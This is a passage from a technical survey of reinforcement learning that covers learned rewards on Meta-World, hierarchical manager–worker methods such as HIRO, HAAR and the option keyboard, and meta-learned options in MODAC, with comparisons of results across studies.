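Each update of the reward network uses 30 lifetimes, or 180,000 steps in the environment. Training continued until at least 200 updates had passed without appreciable improvement, and those 200 updates alone take 36 million steps.

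### The Meta-World benchmark

The tasks come from Meta-World, a simulation of a Sawyer robot arm with 50 kinds of task, such as pushing a puck or opening a drawer. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. Each action is four numbers, three for moving the hand and one for the gripper. The agent observes 39 numbers, which give the hand's position, how far the gripper is open, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same information from the previous step, and the goal's position. In the meta-learning benchmarks, the three goal coordinates are always zero, so the agent must find the goal through experience.

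Every task has a hand-written dense reward, which gives feedback at each step. *Meta-World* (2019) built these rewards from shared components for reaching, grasping and placing, so that a learner could benefit from what the tasks have in common. The developers later replaced them with a second set, V2, whose values run from 0 to 10 on every task.

McLean and colleagues trained PaCo, a method for learning several tasks at once, on the same ten tasks with both sets of rewards. It succeeded 26.2% of the time with the original rewards and 73.6% with V2, so success rates from papers that used different versions are not comparable. Pappalardo and colleagues used V2.

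With the V2 rewards, PPO reaches a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks after 20 million steps. Pappalardo and colleagues gave their learners 4,000 steps, one five-thousandth as many.

### New goal positions

Pappalardo and colleagues first tested task variations on three ML1 benchmarks: reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button. They chose these arbitrarily from tasks where an agent with the dense reward made some progress within one lifetime. They trained the reward network on the 50 training positions of the goal, door or button, then used it to train new policies from scratch on the 50 test positions. The outer loop had evaluated its learners using dense rewards, but the test tasks gave only a sparse signal of success.

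Policies trained on the sparse reward made little or no progress. Those trained on the learned reward did significantly better, and also beat policies trained on the dense reward. The learned reward worked about as well on the new positions as on the training positions.

The comparison with the dense reward is striking because the dense reward depends on the goal's true position, which the agent cannot observe. However, the outer loop had optimised the learned reward for this short lifetime, while V2's designers aimed for success after 20 million steps. The learned reward also contained knowledge from many earlier lifetimes on the same kind of task.

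The result shows that a learned reward can speed up early learning. It does not show whether the policy would keep improving over a million steps or would get worse, as happened with some learned rewards on Cliff Walking and CartPole. The experiment also did not test transfer to another algorithm, because the learner was PPO with the same settings in training and testing. The small number of random seeds makes the exact size of the gain uncertain.

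The three tasks probably differ in how much the reward must help the learner handle new positions. A door or button is an object, so its position should appear in the observations even when the goal coordinates are zero. In the reaching task, nothing visible marks the goal, so the reward network has to help the learner search for it.

### Five new kinds of task

For ML10, the reward network trained on ten classes of task, including inserting a peg, opening a window and putting a ball in a basket. Pappalardo and colleagues normalised the extrinsic rewards separately for each class, so that a class with larger rewards would not dominate training. Four of the five test classes resemble a training class:

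| Test class | Most similar training class |
|---|---|
| Close a door | Open a door |
| Open a drawer | Close a drawer |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | Sweep a puck off the table |
| Place a puck on a shelf | Place a puck at a goal |
| Pull a lever | No close match |

New policies had a very low success rate on these five classes, although it rose somewhat with further updates. The reward transferred well to new positions but lost most of its benefit on new classes.

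The similarities in the table may have made learning harder in some cases. A reward that encourages opening doors could lead the learner away from closing one. The reward network also receives no label for the task class, so it has to infer the aim from the learner's experience. A learner that rarely succeeds provides little evidence of that aim. The experiment cannot separate these problems from the effects of short lifetimes or too few training classes.

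Training on more classes may not be enough to improve performance on new ones. McLean and colleagues trained MAML on sets of 10, 25 and 45 classes, and its success on new classes was about the same each time. They suggest that future benchmarks should fill the gap between ML1 and ML10 with a wider range of tasks. However, their experiment transferred policies, and a learned reward might respond differently to more varied training.

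Pappalardo and colleagues also ran MAML in their own setting. It generalised to some extent to the new ML10 classes and behaved sensibly from the first episode, but more experience did not improve its policy there.

### Learning an advantage instead of a reward

PPO converts rewards into advantages before using them to change a policy. Advantages estimate how much better each action turned out than expected, and the expectation comes from a second network, the critic. With the settings in these experiments, a reward also gives partial credit to earlier actions, and this credit halves about every 11 steps further back.

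Pappalardo and colleagues tried a version in which the outer agent outputs the advantage directly. The inner learner then needs no critic, and the network scores each step separately instead of spreading credit back to earlier steps. They compared the two versions on reaching, button pressing and ML10.

The learned advantages did slightly better overall, but the difference was statistically significant only for button pressing and the ten training classes of ML10. On the new classes, both versions had very low success rates. The learned advantages may have helped because they avoid the need to train a new critic, which has little time to become accurate in 4,000 steps. The benefit might shrink in longer lifetimes.

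A learned reward is easier to use with other learners than a learned advantage, because every standard reinforcement learning algorithm accepts rewards. Q-learning, for example, does not use an advantage supplied from outside. The advantage network replaces more of the learning process and is a step towards learning the complete update rule.

### A reward agent that transferred to new classes

*Centralized Reward Agent for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results on new Meta-World classes. Its method, CenRA, extends ReLara by training one reward agent together with a separate policy for each training task. Each policy trains on the task's sparse reward plus half of the learned reward. The reward agent samples more from tasks that have poor recent results or differ most from the others.

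The reward agent also trains by reinforcement learning, but its outer loop is less strict than Pappalardo and colleagues'. It credits each learned reward with extrinsic reward from the same step onwards, even though the policy has not yet had a chance to learn from that learned reward, and it does not score the learned reward on a series of new learners.

Ma and colleagues paired the trained reward agent with new policies on tasks it had not encountered. A successful attempt earns an extrinsic reward of 1, so the returns below are roughly success rates. They use the name ML50 for a test with 45 training classes and five new ones. The pickup task is set in a three-dimensional maze.

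| Rewards for the new policy | ML10 | ML50 | 3D pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0.228 | 0.210 | 0.158 |
| Sparse reward and a new reward agent (ReLara) | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.263 |
| Sparse reward and the frozen reward agent | 0.887 | 0.809 | 0.678 |
| Sparse reward and the old reward agent, still learning | 0.902 | 0.824 | 0.963 |

The third row is a relearning test on new task classes, which the frozen reward passes. Continuing to train the reward agent added little on Meta-World but a lot on the pickup task, where the frozen reward was useful but incomplete.

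These results are consistent with the failure on ML10 described above, because the new policies also received the sparse task reward, trained for more steps, and learned with SAC, which reuses stored experience. Ma and colleagues set aside 10,000 steps for initial data collection alone, more than a whole lifetime in the other study. The sparse reward alone also led to some success, so the policies did not need the learned reward in every case to find the goal. Running both reward agents with the same learner and the same number of steps would show how much of the gap comes from the rewards themselves.

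## Managers that set goals for workers

Pappalardo and colleagues' reward agent learns from what happens after the learner has updated its policy. A manager changes the worker's reward during an episode, usually by setting a new goal, and learns from the extrinsic reward the worker collects while pursuing it. The manager therefore learns which goals suit the worker's current skill level rather than which rewards would train a beginner well.

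### Rewarding obedience in a maze

Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), divided a maze of 32 × 32 squares into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, and assigned a manager to every area at every level. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy can order the level below it to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current area. All the managers learn by Q-learning, and only the lowest level moves the agent.

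Each level earns its reward by carrying out the command from above, whether or not the command was sensible. If the command is "east" and the agent moves north, the lower level gets no reward, even if the goal lies to the north. Dayan and Hinton call this reward hiding. It lets the lower levels learn to get around the maze before the agent has found the goal.

The feudal system began more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves on impossible or badly chosen commands. Later it learned much faster because a high-level manager could send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze. Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal and saw a similar pattern. The agent kept its low-level skills, which were still useful, but was slow to stop searching in the old place. This test transferred learned behaviour within one agent and trained no new worker. Dayan and Hinton made little effort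 to tune either system, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The design has drawbacks. Every lower-level manager has to learn to obey every command it can be given, including ones that are never useful, and the division into squares sometimes rules out the shortest path.

### HIRO and the distance to a goal

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to simulated robots. Their method, HIRO, has one manager and one worker. Every c steps, the manager outputs a goal gₜ, which is the change it wants in the robot's position and the positions of its limbs. The worker's reward is the negative distance between the state it reaches and the state the manager asked for:

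rₜ = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

Between the manager's decisions, a fixed rule updates the goal so that the target stays in the same place:

gₜ₊₁ = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁

For example, suppose a robot's state is just its position on a floor. If it stands at (2, 1) and its goal is (4, 4), the target is (6, 5). If it moves to (3, 1), it still has (3, 4) to go, a distance of 5, so the worker's reward is −5. If it moves the wrong way, to (1, 1), the remaining distance is about 6.4 and the reward is −6.4. After the move to (3, 1), the goal becomes (3, 4), which still points to (6, 5).

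In HIRO, the researchers fixed the form of the worker's reward by hand, and the manager chooses only the goal. The manager can get the worker to save energy or keep away from a wall only by picking a different target. HIRO therefore has no learned reward in the sense of the optimal reward problem. Other methods learn the reward used to train each skill, or have a language model write it.

In HIRO, the manager learns from stored records to need less new experience, but old records can mislead it because the worker keeps changing. Each record contains a state, a goal, the extrinsic reward over the next c steps and the state at the end. Suppose an early worker was given the goal "5 metres east" and stumbled 1 metre north. The record links the eastward goal to the results of moving north, although the current worker would go east.

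HIRO corrects such records by replacing the old goal with one that would make the current worker repeat the recorded actions. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually took place, and eight random goals near that change. It keeps the candidate g̃ with the highest value of

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is a recorded action and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current worker would choose in the same state. In the example, the winner would probably be a goal close to "1 metre north".

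Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on four tasks with a four-legged "ant". In Gather it collects apples and avoids bombs, and in Maze it walks round a U-shaped corridor. In Push it must shove a block out of its way, and in Fall it must push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it. The table gives the best result within 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Gather (score) | Maze | Push | Fall |
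|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Manager with frozen, pre-trained skills (SNN4HRL) | 1.92 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Flat agent with an exploration bonus (VIME) | 1.42 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Goals in a learned representation (based on FeUdal Networks) | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A flat agent, which has a single policy and no manager, made almost no progress without the exploration bonus. The last row is the researchers' approximation of FeUdal Networks, whose code was not available. Its failure suggests that one advantage of a fixed distance is giving the worker a meaningful reward from the first step, before any representation has formed. Relabelling helped most on Push and Fall, while HIRO did fairly well without it on the easier tasks. HIRO learned each task from scratch, so its results do not show whether a trained manager or worker would be useful on a new task.

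### Using the manager's advantage as the reward

HIRO's reward depends on coordinates in which a shorter distance means real progress. Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, did without goals. In their method, HAAR, the manager picks one of six skills and runs it for k steps. The worker's reward for each of those steps is the manager's advantage divided by k:

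r = [ R + γV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ) ] / k

R is the extrinsic reward collected during the k steps, and V is the manager's estimate of the extrinsic reward still to come. Suppose a skill runs for ten steps without any extrinsic reward, V rises from 40 to 50, and γ is 0.99. The worker gets (0.99 × 50 − 40)/10 = 0.95 per step. If V falls to 30 instead, the worker gets −1.03 per step.

The formula is still hand-written, but its values come from what the manager has learned about the task. These values help little until the manager has had some success, so HAAR starts with pre-trained skills. HAAR also gives all k steps the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't.

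Li and colleagues argue that a worker that increases this reward should also increase the extrinsic return, because the discounted sum of the advantages a new policy collects, measured against the old policy's values, equals the gain in extrinsic return. The argument requires that only one level changes at a time, that each update improves that level's objective, and that the discount factors are close to 1. But in practice HAAR updates both levels from the same experience. In an ant maze, this was about twice as fast as alternating between the levels and reached the same success rate.

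The experiments used an ant in a maze, a swimming robot in a maze, and an ant gathering food. The robots sensed their own joints and measured distances to nearby objects with 20 rays, but did not know their coordinates. HAAR learned faster than SNN4HRL on all three tasks and reached better final results, although both began with the same skills. With HAAR, the swimmer succeeded almost every time after fewer than 200 training iterations. A flat agent almost never reached the goal in either maze. HIRO did no better than the flat agent in the ant maze, but it could not compute useful distances without coordinates.

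To test transfer, Li and colleagues moved a trained manager and worker to a mirrored maze and a spiral maze. Transferring both policies gave the agent a head start, especially in the spiral maze, and transferring only the worker's skills made learning significantly faster than starting from scratch. The researchers did not train a new worker on a reward from the old maze.

### Choosing weights instead of goals

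The option keyboard gives the manager more control over the content of the reward. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard*, start with several hand-written reward signals e₁, e₂, … and let the manager choose a weight for each:

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

The worker seeks signals with positive weights and avoids those with negative weights. Training a new worker for every set of weights would take far too long, so the agent learns one basic skill per signal and stores how much of every signal each skill can expect to collect. Because the combined reward is a weighted sum of the signals, applying the same weights to the stored values gives the value of each skill under the new reward. The agent then takes the action with the highest value under any of the skills. If the values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well on the combined reward as any basic skill, but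 it may fall short of the best possible policy.

Suppose food to the left contains 5 units of nutrient 1, food to the right contains 5 units of nutrient 2, and food straight ahead contains 4 units of each. The skill for nutrient 1 goes left and the skill for nutrient 2 goes right. With weights (1, 1), the values are 5 for left, 5 for right and 8 for straight ahead, so the agent goes straight ahead, which neither skill would do. With weights (1, −1), the values are 5, −5 and 0, so the agent goes left.

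In the first experiment, an agent had to keep two nutrients within a healthy range by collecting three types of food in a grid. The manager chose from eight sets of weights, whose values were −1, 0 or 1. Barreto and colleagues compared this manager with one that could use only the two basic skills, and with a flat Q-learning agent. The target range for the nutrients determined which of these two baselines did better. Combining the skills produced useful behaviour even where the separate skills helped little.

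In the second experiment, a four-legged robot earned a reward of 1 each time it reached a target, which then moved elsewhere. The robot first learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, for eight steps at a time. Managers then combined these skills so that the robot could walk in four, six or eight directions, or in any direction. These managers performed much better than one restricted to the three original directions. A larger choice of directions slowed learning but improved the final result. A flat agent struggled because it rarely reached the target by chance.

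All the managers in the arena used the same stored values. The skills therefore transferred between managers, but only within one environment. No worker trained on a combined reward, so the experiment did not test whether a worker could learn a new policy from one.

### Meta-learning only the manager

In *MGHRL*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2020) used meta-learning to train the manager and gave the worker a simple reward. The manager uses PEARL, a meta-learning method that infers a short description of the current task from recent experience and gives it to the policy as an input. The worker, which moves a robot's gripper, trains separately by ordinary reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 0 if the gripper is close enough to the goal and −1 otherwise.

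For each of four kinds of task, Fu and colleagues trained on 50 tasks and tested on 10 others with different goals and starting positions. They compared MGHRL with PEARL alone, using either a dense or a sparse reward, and with HAC, a two-level agent without meta-learning.

| Task | MGHRL | PEARL, dense reward | PEARL, sparse reward | HAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
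| Push a box | 76% | 61% | 15% | 41% |
| Slide a puck | 36% | 5% | 6% | 23% |
| Pick up and place a box | 92% | 98% | 47% | 13% |

MGHRL also generally did better than PEARL when training mixed two or three kinds of task, such as pushing and sliding. The test tasks were again variations of the kinds used in training, not new kinds of task.

The manager's and worker's policies both carried over to the test tasks. Fu and colleagues expect that a manager could also be reused with a new worker, just as someone who can ride a bicycle already knows that a motorcycle needs balancing. They left this for future work. Testing it would be close to a relearning test, because the old manager's goals would define the reward for the new worker's policy.

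### How much of the benefit is exploration?

HIRO solved tasks that a flat agent could not, but that comparison does not show which part of the hierarchy helped. When the agent can observe the full state, a flat policy can in principle be as good as any hierarchy. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined HIRO's parts separately on four ant tasks. Two were similar to Maze and Push, and in the other two the ant had to move a small block to a target.

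They first trained a flat agent alongside HIRO. The flat agent drew 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. It also used multi-step rewards, which sum the extrinsic reward over several steps (here three) before relying on a value estimate. This agent roughly matched HIRO on three tasks and was slightly worse in the maze. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but only its own experience made almost no progress, so the hierarchy had helped mainly by producing better experience.

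Next they built two flat methods that explore similarly to a hierarchy. Explore & Exploit trains one policy on the extrinsic reward and another to reach random goals, and switches between them at random after a fixed number of steps. Switching Ensemble switches in the same way among five policies, all trained on the extrinsic reward. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short on the Push task. Keeping the same policy for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step.

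Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit on these tasks came from exploration. Their results on the worker's reward are more mixed. Explore & Exploit trains a policy on the distance to a goal, so that kind of reward can be useful even without a manager to choose the goals, but Switching Ensemble did almost as well with no goals. The study covered only a few tasks and designs, and did not test whether hierarchy helps with transfer.

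### Hierarchies and flat agents since 2025

Exploration cannot explain why hierarchies also do well offline, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Zhou and Kao (2025) make this point in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, where they examine HIQL, a 2023 method that derives both a manager and a worker from one value function.

HIQL helps partly because nearby goals give a clearer signal. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the goal is 500 steps away, moving one step closer raises the value by about 0.00007, which is easily lost among the errors of a neural network. If the goal is 10 steps away, the same move raises it by about 0.009, nearly 140 times as much.

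Zhou and Kao tested this explanation in a large ant maze. Judging a flat policy's actions by progress towards nearby goals raised its success rate from 16% to 55%, while HIQL reached 90%. They attribute the remaining gap to the data, in which a recorded action is more likely to be a good way to reach a place the robot visited soon afterwards than to reach a distant goal.

Their own method, SAW, first trains a policy on nearby goals and then uses it to teach a flat policy to reach distant ones. Across 20 datasets, the flat policy matched or beat the best existing methods, including HIQL. The agent can therefore gain much of the benefit of a hierarchy during training and act without a manager afterwards. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) similarly concludes from HIQL and SAW that hierarchy helps more by organising exploration and learning than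 by allowing more complex policies.

Larger datasets do not remove the difficulty of long tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues (*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, 2025) trained four standard flat methods on up to a billion recorded steps for each of four hard robot tasks. No method solved all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Making one method's network up to 35 times larger did not solve the problem either. Multi-step rewards helped a flat agent on many tasks, while adding a manager helped on a different set, including the cubes. SHARSA, the method Park and colleagues developed, combines the two and was the only approach with meaningful success on all four tasks, though it did not master them.

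The most recent comparison covers 11 tasks. Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested their hierarchical method, QSO, against five other hierarchical methods and two flat ones, IQL and QC. QC plans several actions at once. These are some of the success rates, averaged over four runs:

| Task | IQL (flat) | QC (flat) | HIQL | QSO |
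|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze with a humanoid | 1% | 0% | 6% | 90% |
| 4 × 4 button puzzle | 71% | 25% | 0% | 92% |
| Moving three cubes | 6% | 23% | 16% | 22% |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle | 100% | 81% | 48% | 72% |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 29% | 32% | 20% | 54% |

The best hierarchies now do much better than flat agents on average, but a flat agent can still do better on a shorter task, and HIQL did worse on average than both flat methods. Wibault and colleagues blame the way HIQL describes goals, which can give the same description to two goals that require different actions. Their comparison does not include SAW, so the gap between QSO and the best flat agent may be smaller than in the table.

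These results support dividing up long tasks, but they are weaker evidence for rewarding a worker by its distance from a goal. The worker policies in SHARSA and QSO learn by copying recorded actions that led to the chosen outcome. In some robot systems, the manager doesn't reward the worker. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a vision-language model plans the task and instructs an existing robot policy. On a real robot, a carefully designed version placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly, compared with 9 for a simple version and 3 for the robot policy without a planner.

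## Learning the reward behind each reusable skill

HIRO rewards its worker with a fixed distance formula. A more flexible design gives each of the worker's skills its own reward function and learns those functions in an outer loop. *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) introduces such an agent, called MODAC (meta-gradients for option discovery using actor-critic). MODAC is hierarchical in both senses, because a manager picks skills during an episode and an outer loop changes the rewards that train the skills.

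### What an option is, and how options collapse

An option has three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for leaving a room might start anywhere in the room, walk towards the door and stop in the doorway. A single action, called a primitive action, counts as an option that always stops after one step.

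Option-Critic (Bacon et al., 2017) learns option policies and terminations by gradient ascent on the task reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes two ways this can fail. The options may shrink until each lasts a single step, or one option may take over and run in every episode. In both cases the agent behaves like a flat one. The task reward alone doesn't prevent this, because primitive actions are enough to solve any task. A common remedy is a deliberation cost, a small penalty for switching options, so the agent switches only for a clear gain. The designer has to choose its size for each environment.

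### The four networks in MODAC

MODAC gives each option its own learned reward and trains only the manager directly on the task reward, whereas Option-Critic trains every option on the task reward.

| Network | Input | Output | Trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | State and task | An option or a primitive action | Extrinsic reward, in the inner loop |
| Option policies | State | An action, for each option | The option's learned reward, in the inner loop |
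| Option rewards | State | A reward for every action, for each option | Meta-gradient, in the outer loop |
| Option terminations | State | A probability of stopping, for each option | Meta-gradient, in the outer loop |

An option can start in any state, and the manager learns where each one is useful.

Only the manager receives a description of the task, such as the position of the goal. If the option policies also received it, a single option could learn to walk to whichever goal it was given and solve all the training tasks by itself, and the agent might learn no reusable skills. An option without this information has to learn something that helps with several goals, such as getting to a particular room.

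The manager can also choose primitive actions, so a poor set of options can slow down learning but cannot make a task unsolvable. Veeriah and colleagues give the example of a building in which every option leads to a doorway. These options alone cannot take the agent to a goal in the middle of a room, but the manager can use them to reach the right doorway and then walk the last few steps with primitive actions.

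### The inner and outer loops

In the inner loop, the manager picks option o for task g, and the option acts for n steps until it stops. Both then learn from those steps by an actor-critic update. Leaving out the terms that train the value estimates v, the updates are

θ_o ← θ_o + α (G_o − v_o(s)) ∇ log π_o(a | s)

θ_M ← θ_M + α (G_M − v_M(s, g)) ∇ log π_M(o | s, g)

The first line makes an action more likely if it led to more learned reward than the option expected. The second makes the choice of option more likely if it led to more extrinsic reward than the manager expected. The two returns are

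G_o = Σ (1 − βₜ₊ⱼ)ʲ r̂ₜ₊ⱼ + (1 − βₜ₊ₙ)ⁿ⁺¹ v_o(sₜ₊ₙ)

G_M = Σ γʲ rₜ₊ⱼ − γⁿc + γⁿ⁺¹ v_M(sₜ₊ₙ, g)

where both sums run over the steps j from 1 to n. Here r̂ is the option's learned reward, r is the extrinsic reward, β is the option's probability of stopping, and c is a switching cost that the manager pays when an option ends.

The probability of stopping acts as a discount factor in the option's return. A reward five steps ahead counts for 59% of its value if the option has a 10% chance of stopping at every step, but only 3% if the chance is 50%. The termination network therefore affects both when an option stops and how heavily future rewards count while it is learning.

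The outer loop collects new experience with the updated policies, often on a different task, and changes the parameters η of the reward and termination networks:

η ← η + α_η (G_M − v_M(s, g)) ∇_η log π_o(a | s)

The parameters of π_o depend on η because the learned rewards and terminations determined its recent updates, so this is a meta-gradient like LIRPG's. Suppose an option walks through the doorway of the upper-right room, and the manager then reaches its goal sooner than expected. The outer loop changes the option's rewards and terminations in the direction that would have made those steps more likely. On another task, the goal may be elsewhere in the same room, where the same steps help again. If the goal is in a different room, the manager can pick a different option, and the outer loop adjusts that one instead.

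MODAC differentiates through five updates of the option policies. The supplement to *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* describes the resulting gradient as approximate because it ignores how changing the rewards would alter the manager. The formula also has no term for the direct effect of stopping an option, which is that the manager chooses again, so the termination network learns only through its role as a discount. In Option-Critic, by contrast, the termination function learns directly from whether the current option is worth more or less than the alternatives.

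### A price for every decision

The switching cost in MODAC serves the same purpose as the deliberation cost in Option-Critic. Suppose reaching a goal ten steps away gives a reward of 1, each decision subtracts 0.05, and there is no discounting. A manager that picks ten primitive actions gets a return of 0.5, while one that picks two five-step options gets 0.9.

The G_M used in the outer loop also includes this penalty, which favours rewards and terminations that let the manager make fewer decisions. MODAC's outer score is therefore the extrinsic reward minus this penalty, which the designer has to tune. In the grid world, Veeriah and colleagues tried seven values from 0 to 0.07, and options trained with a penalty of 0.05 were the most useful on new tasks.

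### Four rooms

The grid world had four connected rooms, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The training goals were in three of the rooms and changed from episode to episode. After 10 million frames of training with four options, three of the options each led the agent into one of those rooms from anywhere in the grid. The fourth led to either of two of those rooms, depending on where the agent started, and the manager rarely used it by the end of training. The options lasted 5.46 steps on average.

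The number of options changed what they learned. With two options, one led to the upper-left room and the other covered the remaining two. With eight, five led to the rooms with goals, two moved left, and one had no clear destination. Veeriah and colleagues suggest that the manager picked the last three less often during training, so they had less chance to develop.

The researchers tested the options by freezing their policies and terminations and training new managers to use them. Each manager started with random weights and learned to reach one goal that had not appeared in training, without a switching cost. Over six runs, these managers learned much faster than a flat agent and faster than managers using options from MLSH (described below) or Option-Critic.

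The new managers chose an option 56% of the time. Since options last longer than primitive actions, options controlled more than 85% of the agent's steps. The faster learning is better evidence that the options helped than these figures are, because a manager choosing at random might produce similar figures. The usual four-room grid has four primitive actions, and if this one does too, a random manager would pick an option half the time and options would control about 85% of the steps.

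### Larger mazes and Atari games

Veeriah and colleagues then used DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person, three-dimensional tasks. They chose four sets of navigation tasks, each with an easy version for training and a hard version for testing. In two sets, the agent has to find a goal in a maze, and one of these sets also has obstructions. In the other two, it looks for rewarding objects. The hard versions have larger mazes or more objects. The layout changes in every episode, so an option cannot succeed by memorising a route.

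In each set, MODAC learned five options from 200 million frames of the easy version, and these options lasted 12 steps on average. New managers then learned the hard version with the options frozen. Averaged over six runs, the managers learned faster than a flat agent on all four sets and ended with higher performance on three. They also did better than managers with options from MLSH or Option-Critic on all four. The managers picked options in 64% of their choices, so options controlled more than 95% of the steps. They mostly used options to explore the maze and primitive actions near the goal.

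The flat agent had never practised on the easy mazes, which could explain part of its disadvantage. On one task set, the researchers trained the options for only 5 or 10 million frames and counted those frames in MODAC's total. MODAC still learned faster than the flat agent, so learning options can save more frames than it uses. Comparing MODAC with a flat agent first trained on the easy mazes would show how much of the gain comes from having options rather than from practice.

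The comparison between MODAC and Option-Critic is more informative about the learned rewards because both methods had the same training tasks and network design, learned when to stop each option, and let the manager use primitive actions. The main difference is that Option-Critic trained its options on the task reward rather than learned rewards, though the two methods also learn terminations differently. MODAC's training took 5 hours 56 minutes on average, compared with 4 hours 46 minutes for Option-Critic and 3 hours 10 minutes for the flat agent.

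A final experiment changed the extrinsic reward between training and testing. In four Atari games, MODAC learned options from artificial tasks that reward the agent for changing parts of the screen. New managers then used these options to maximise the game score. Veeriah and colleagues report that the managers learned faster than a flat agent in all four games and ended with higher scores in three, although they also say that the flat agent learned faster in Ms. Pac-Man. The options were therefore useful for an objective they had not been trained on, though the game and controls stayed the same.

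### Transferring a skill or transferring its reward

None of these tests used the option-reward network, because the option policies were frozen and no longer needed a reward to learn from. Only the trained skills and their stopping rules carried over. The experiments show that skills trained on learned rewards can help a new manager with new goals and larger mazes, but not whether the rewards could train new option policies.

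If the agent's controls were reversed, as in the corridor example, the frozen option for the upper-right room would lead the wrong way, but a reward for entering that room could still train a new worker.

It is uncertain whether MODAC's rewards would pass such a test. The reward network gives a separate value to every action in every state, so it could learn to reward arrival in a room, but it could also learn to reward whichever move the option should make next. The second kind of reward would copy the policy, as the rewards of Sorg, Singh and Lewis's planner can, and would mislead a worker with reversed controls.

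Like LIRPG, MODAC adapts its rewards to policies that never restart, so its outer loop does little to favor rewards that suit untrained policies.

A relearning test would freeze the reward and termination networks, give the option policies new random weights, and train those policies alongside a new manager. Repeating the test with reversed or additional actions, as Zheng and colleagues did in Random ABC, would show whether the rewards are for reaching destinations or for making individual moves.

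### Skills trained on the task reward

Skills that transfer can also be learned without a learned reward. *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies* (Frans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) trains skills directly on the task reward. Its method, MLSH, draws a task, creates a new manager with random weights, and trains the manager for a while with the skills fixed. It then trains the manager and the skills together for a short time, discards the manager, and draws another task.

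The warm-up with fixed skills matters because an untrained manager picks skills at random. If there are two possible destinations and two skills, random choice makes walking to the midpoint the best behaviour for both skills. Once the manager has learned which destination is correct, each skill can specialise in one of them. In a test of this kind, MLSH without the warm-up at first sent both skills to the same place and separated them only gradually.

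Frans and colleagues also transferred the skills themselves to new tasks, as in MODAC's tests. A simulated humanoid learned two separate tasks, walking forwards upright and crawling backwards under an obstacle. On a new task that required first one and then the other, the agent with transferred skills scored 14,333, compared with 6,055 for an agent with a single transferred policy and −643 for a policy trained from scratch.

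In MLSH, every skill runs for a fixed number of steps, and the skills' training does not account for how changing them would affect the manager's learning. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (Kuric and van Hoof, 2022) addressed both limitations with FAMP, a method that applies the idea behind MAML to a hierarchy. The manager takes a few gradient steps on a new task, and the outer loop differentiates through those steps to find option policies and terminations that would have made the adapted manager more successful. FAMP's meta-gradient therefore passes through the manager's updates, whereas MODAC's passes through the workers' updates and leaves out the effect on the manager. Both levels of FAMP train on the task reward.

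| Method | Reward for the option policies | When an option stops | What the outer loop accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-Critic | Task reward | Learned | No outer loop |
| MLSH | Task reward | After a fixed number of steps | Performance after the manager's warm-up |
| FAMP | Task reward | Learned | How the options affect the manager's learning |
| MODAC | A learned reward for each option | Learned | How the rewards affect the options' learning |

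Kuric and van Hoof compared FAMP with MLSH in a grid where a taxi must collect a passenger and drive to a destination, without being told where either is. They trained on 48 combinations of places and tested on 12 others. FAMP adapted faster than MLSH and ended with a better average return, −0.315. An agent that learned each test task from scratch overtook FAMP after more than 200 episodes and reached −0.284. Fixed-length options did worse here, where the taxi has to change direction at exact places.

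FAMP also beat MLSH at steering a four-legged robot through new mazes. There, adapting the option policies along with the manager performed worst among the meta-learning methods. Keeping the skills fixed on a new task therefore seems to help when they are hard to learn.

Kuric and van Hoof did not compare FAMP with MODAC, because MODAC's manager needs the task's identity as input, while FAMP's has to infer it. So it is unclear whether a separate reward for each option gives better skills than the task reward does when the outer loop takes the manager's learning into account. Veeriah and colleagues' comparison of MODAC with MLSH does not settle this either, because their version of MLSH may have been weaker than the original. They do not mention the warm-up or the repeated resets of the manager when describing it.

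### Option rewards since MODAC

As of late 2026, there seems to be little further work on meta-learning option rewards. *Discovering Temporal Structure* includes only MODAC as an example in its discussion of meta-learning. Recent methods usually get option rewards without an outer loop that scores the rewards by later extrinsic return.

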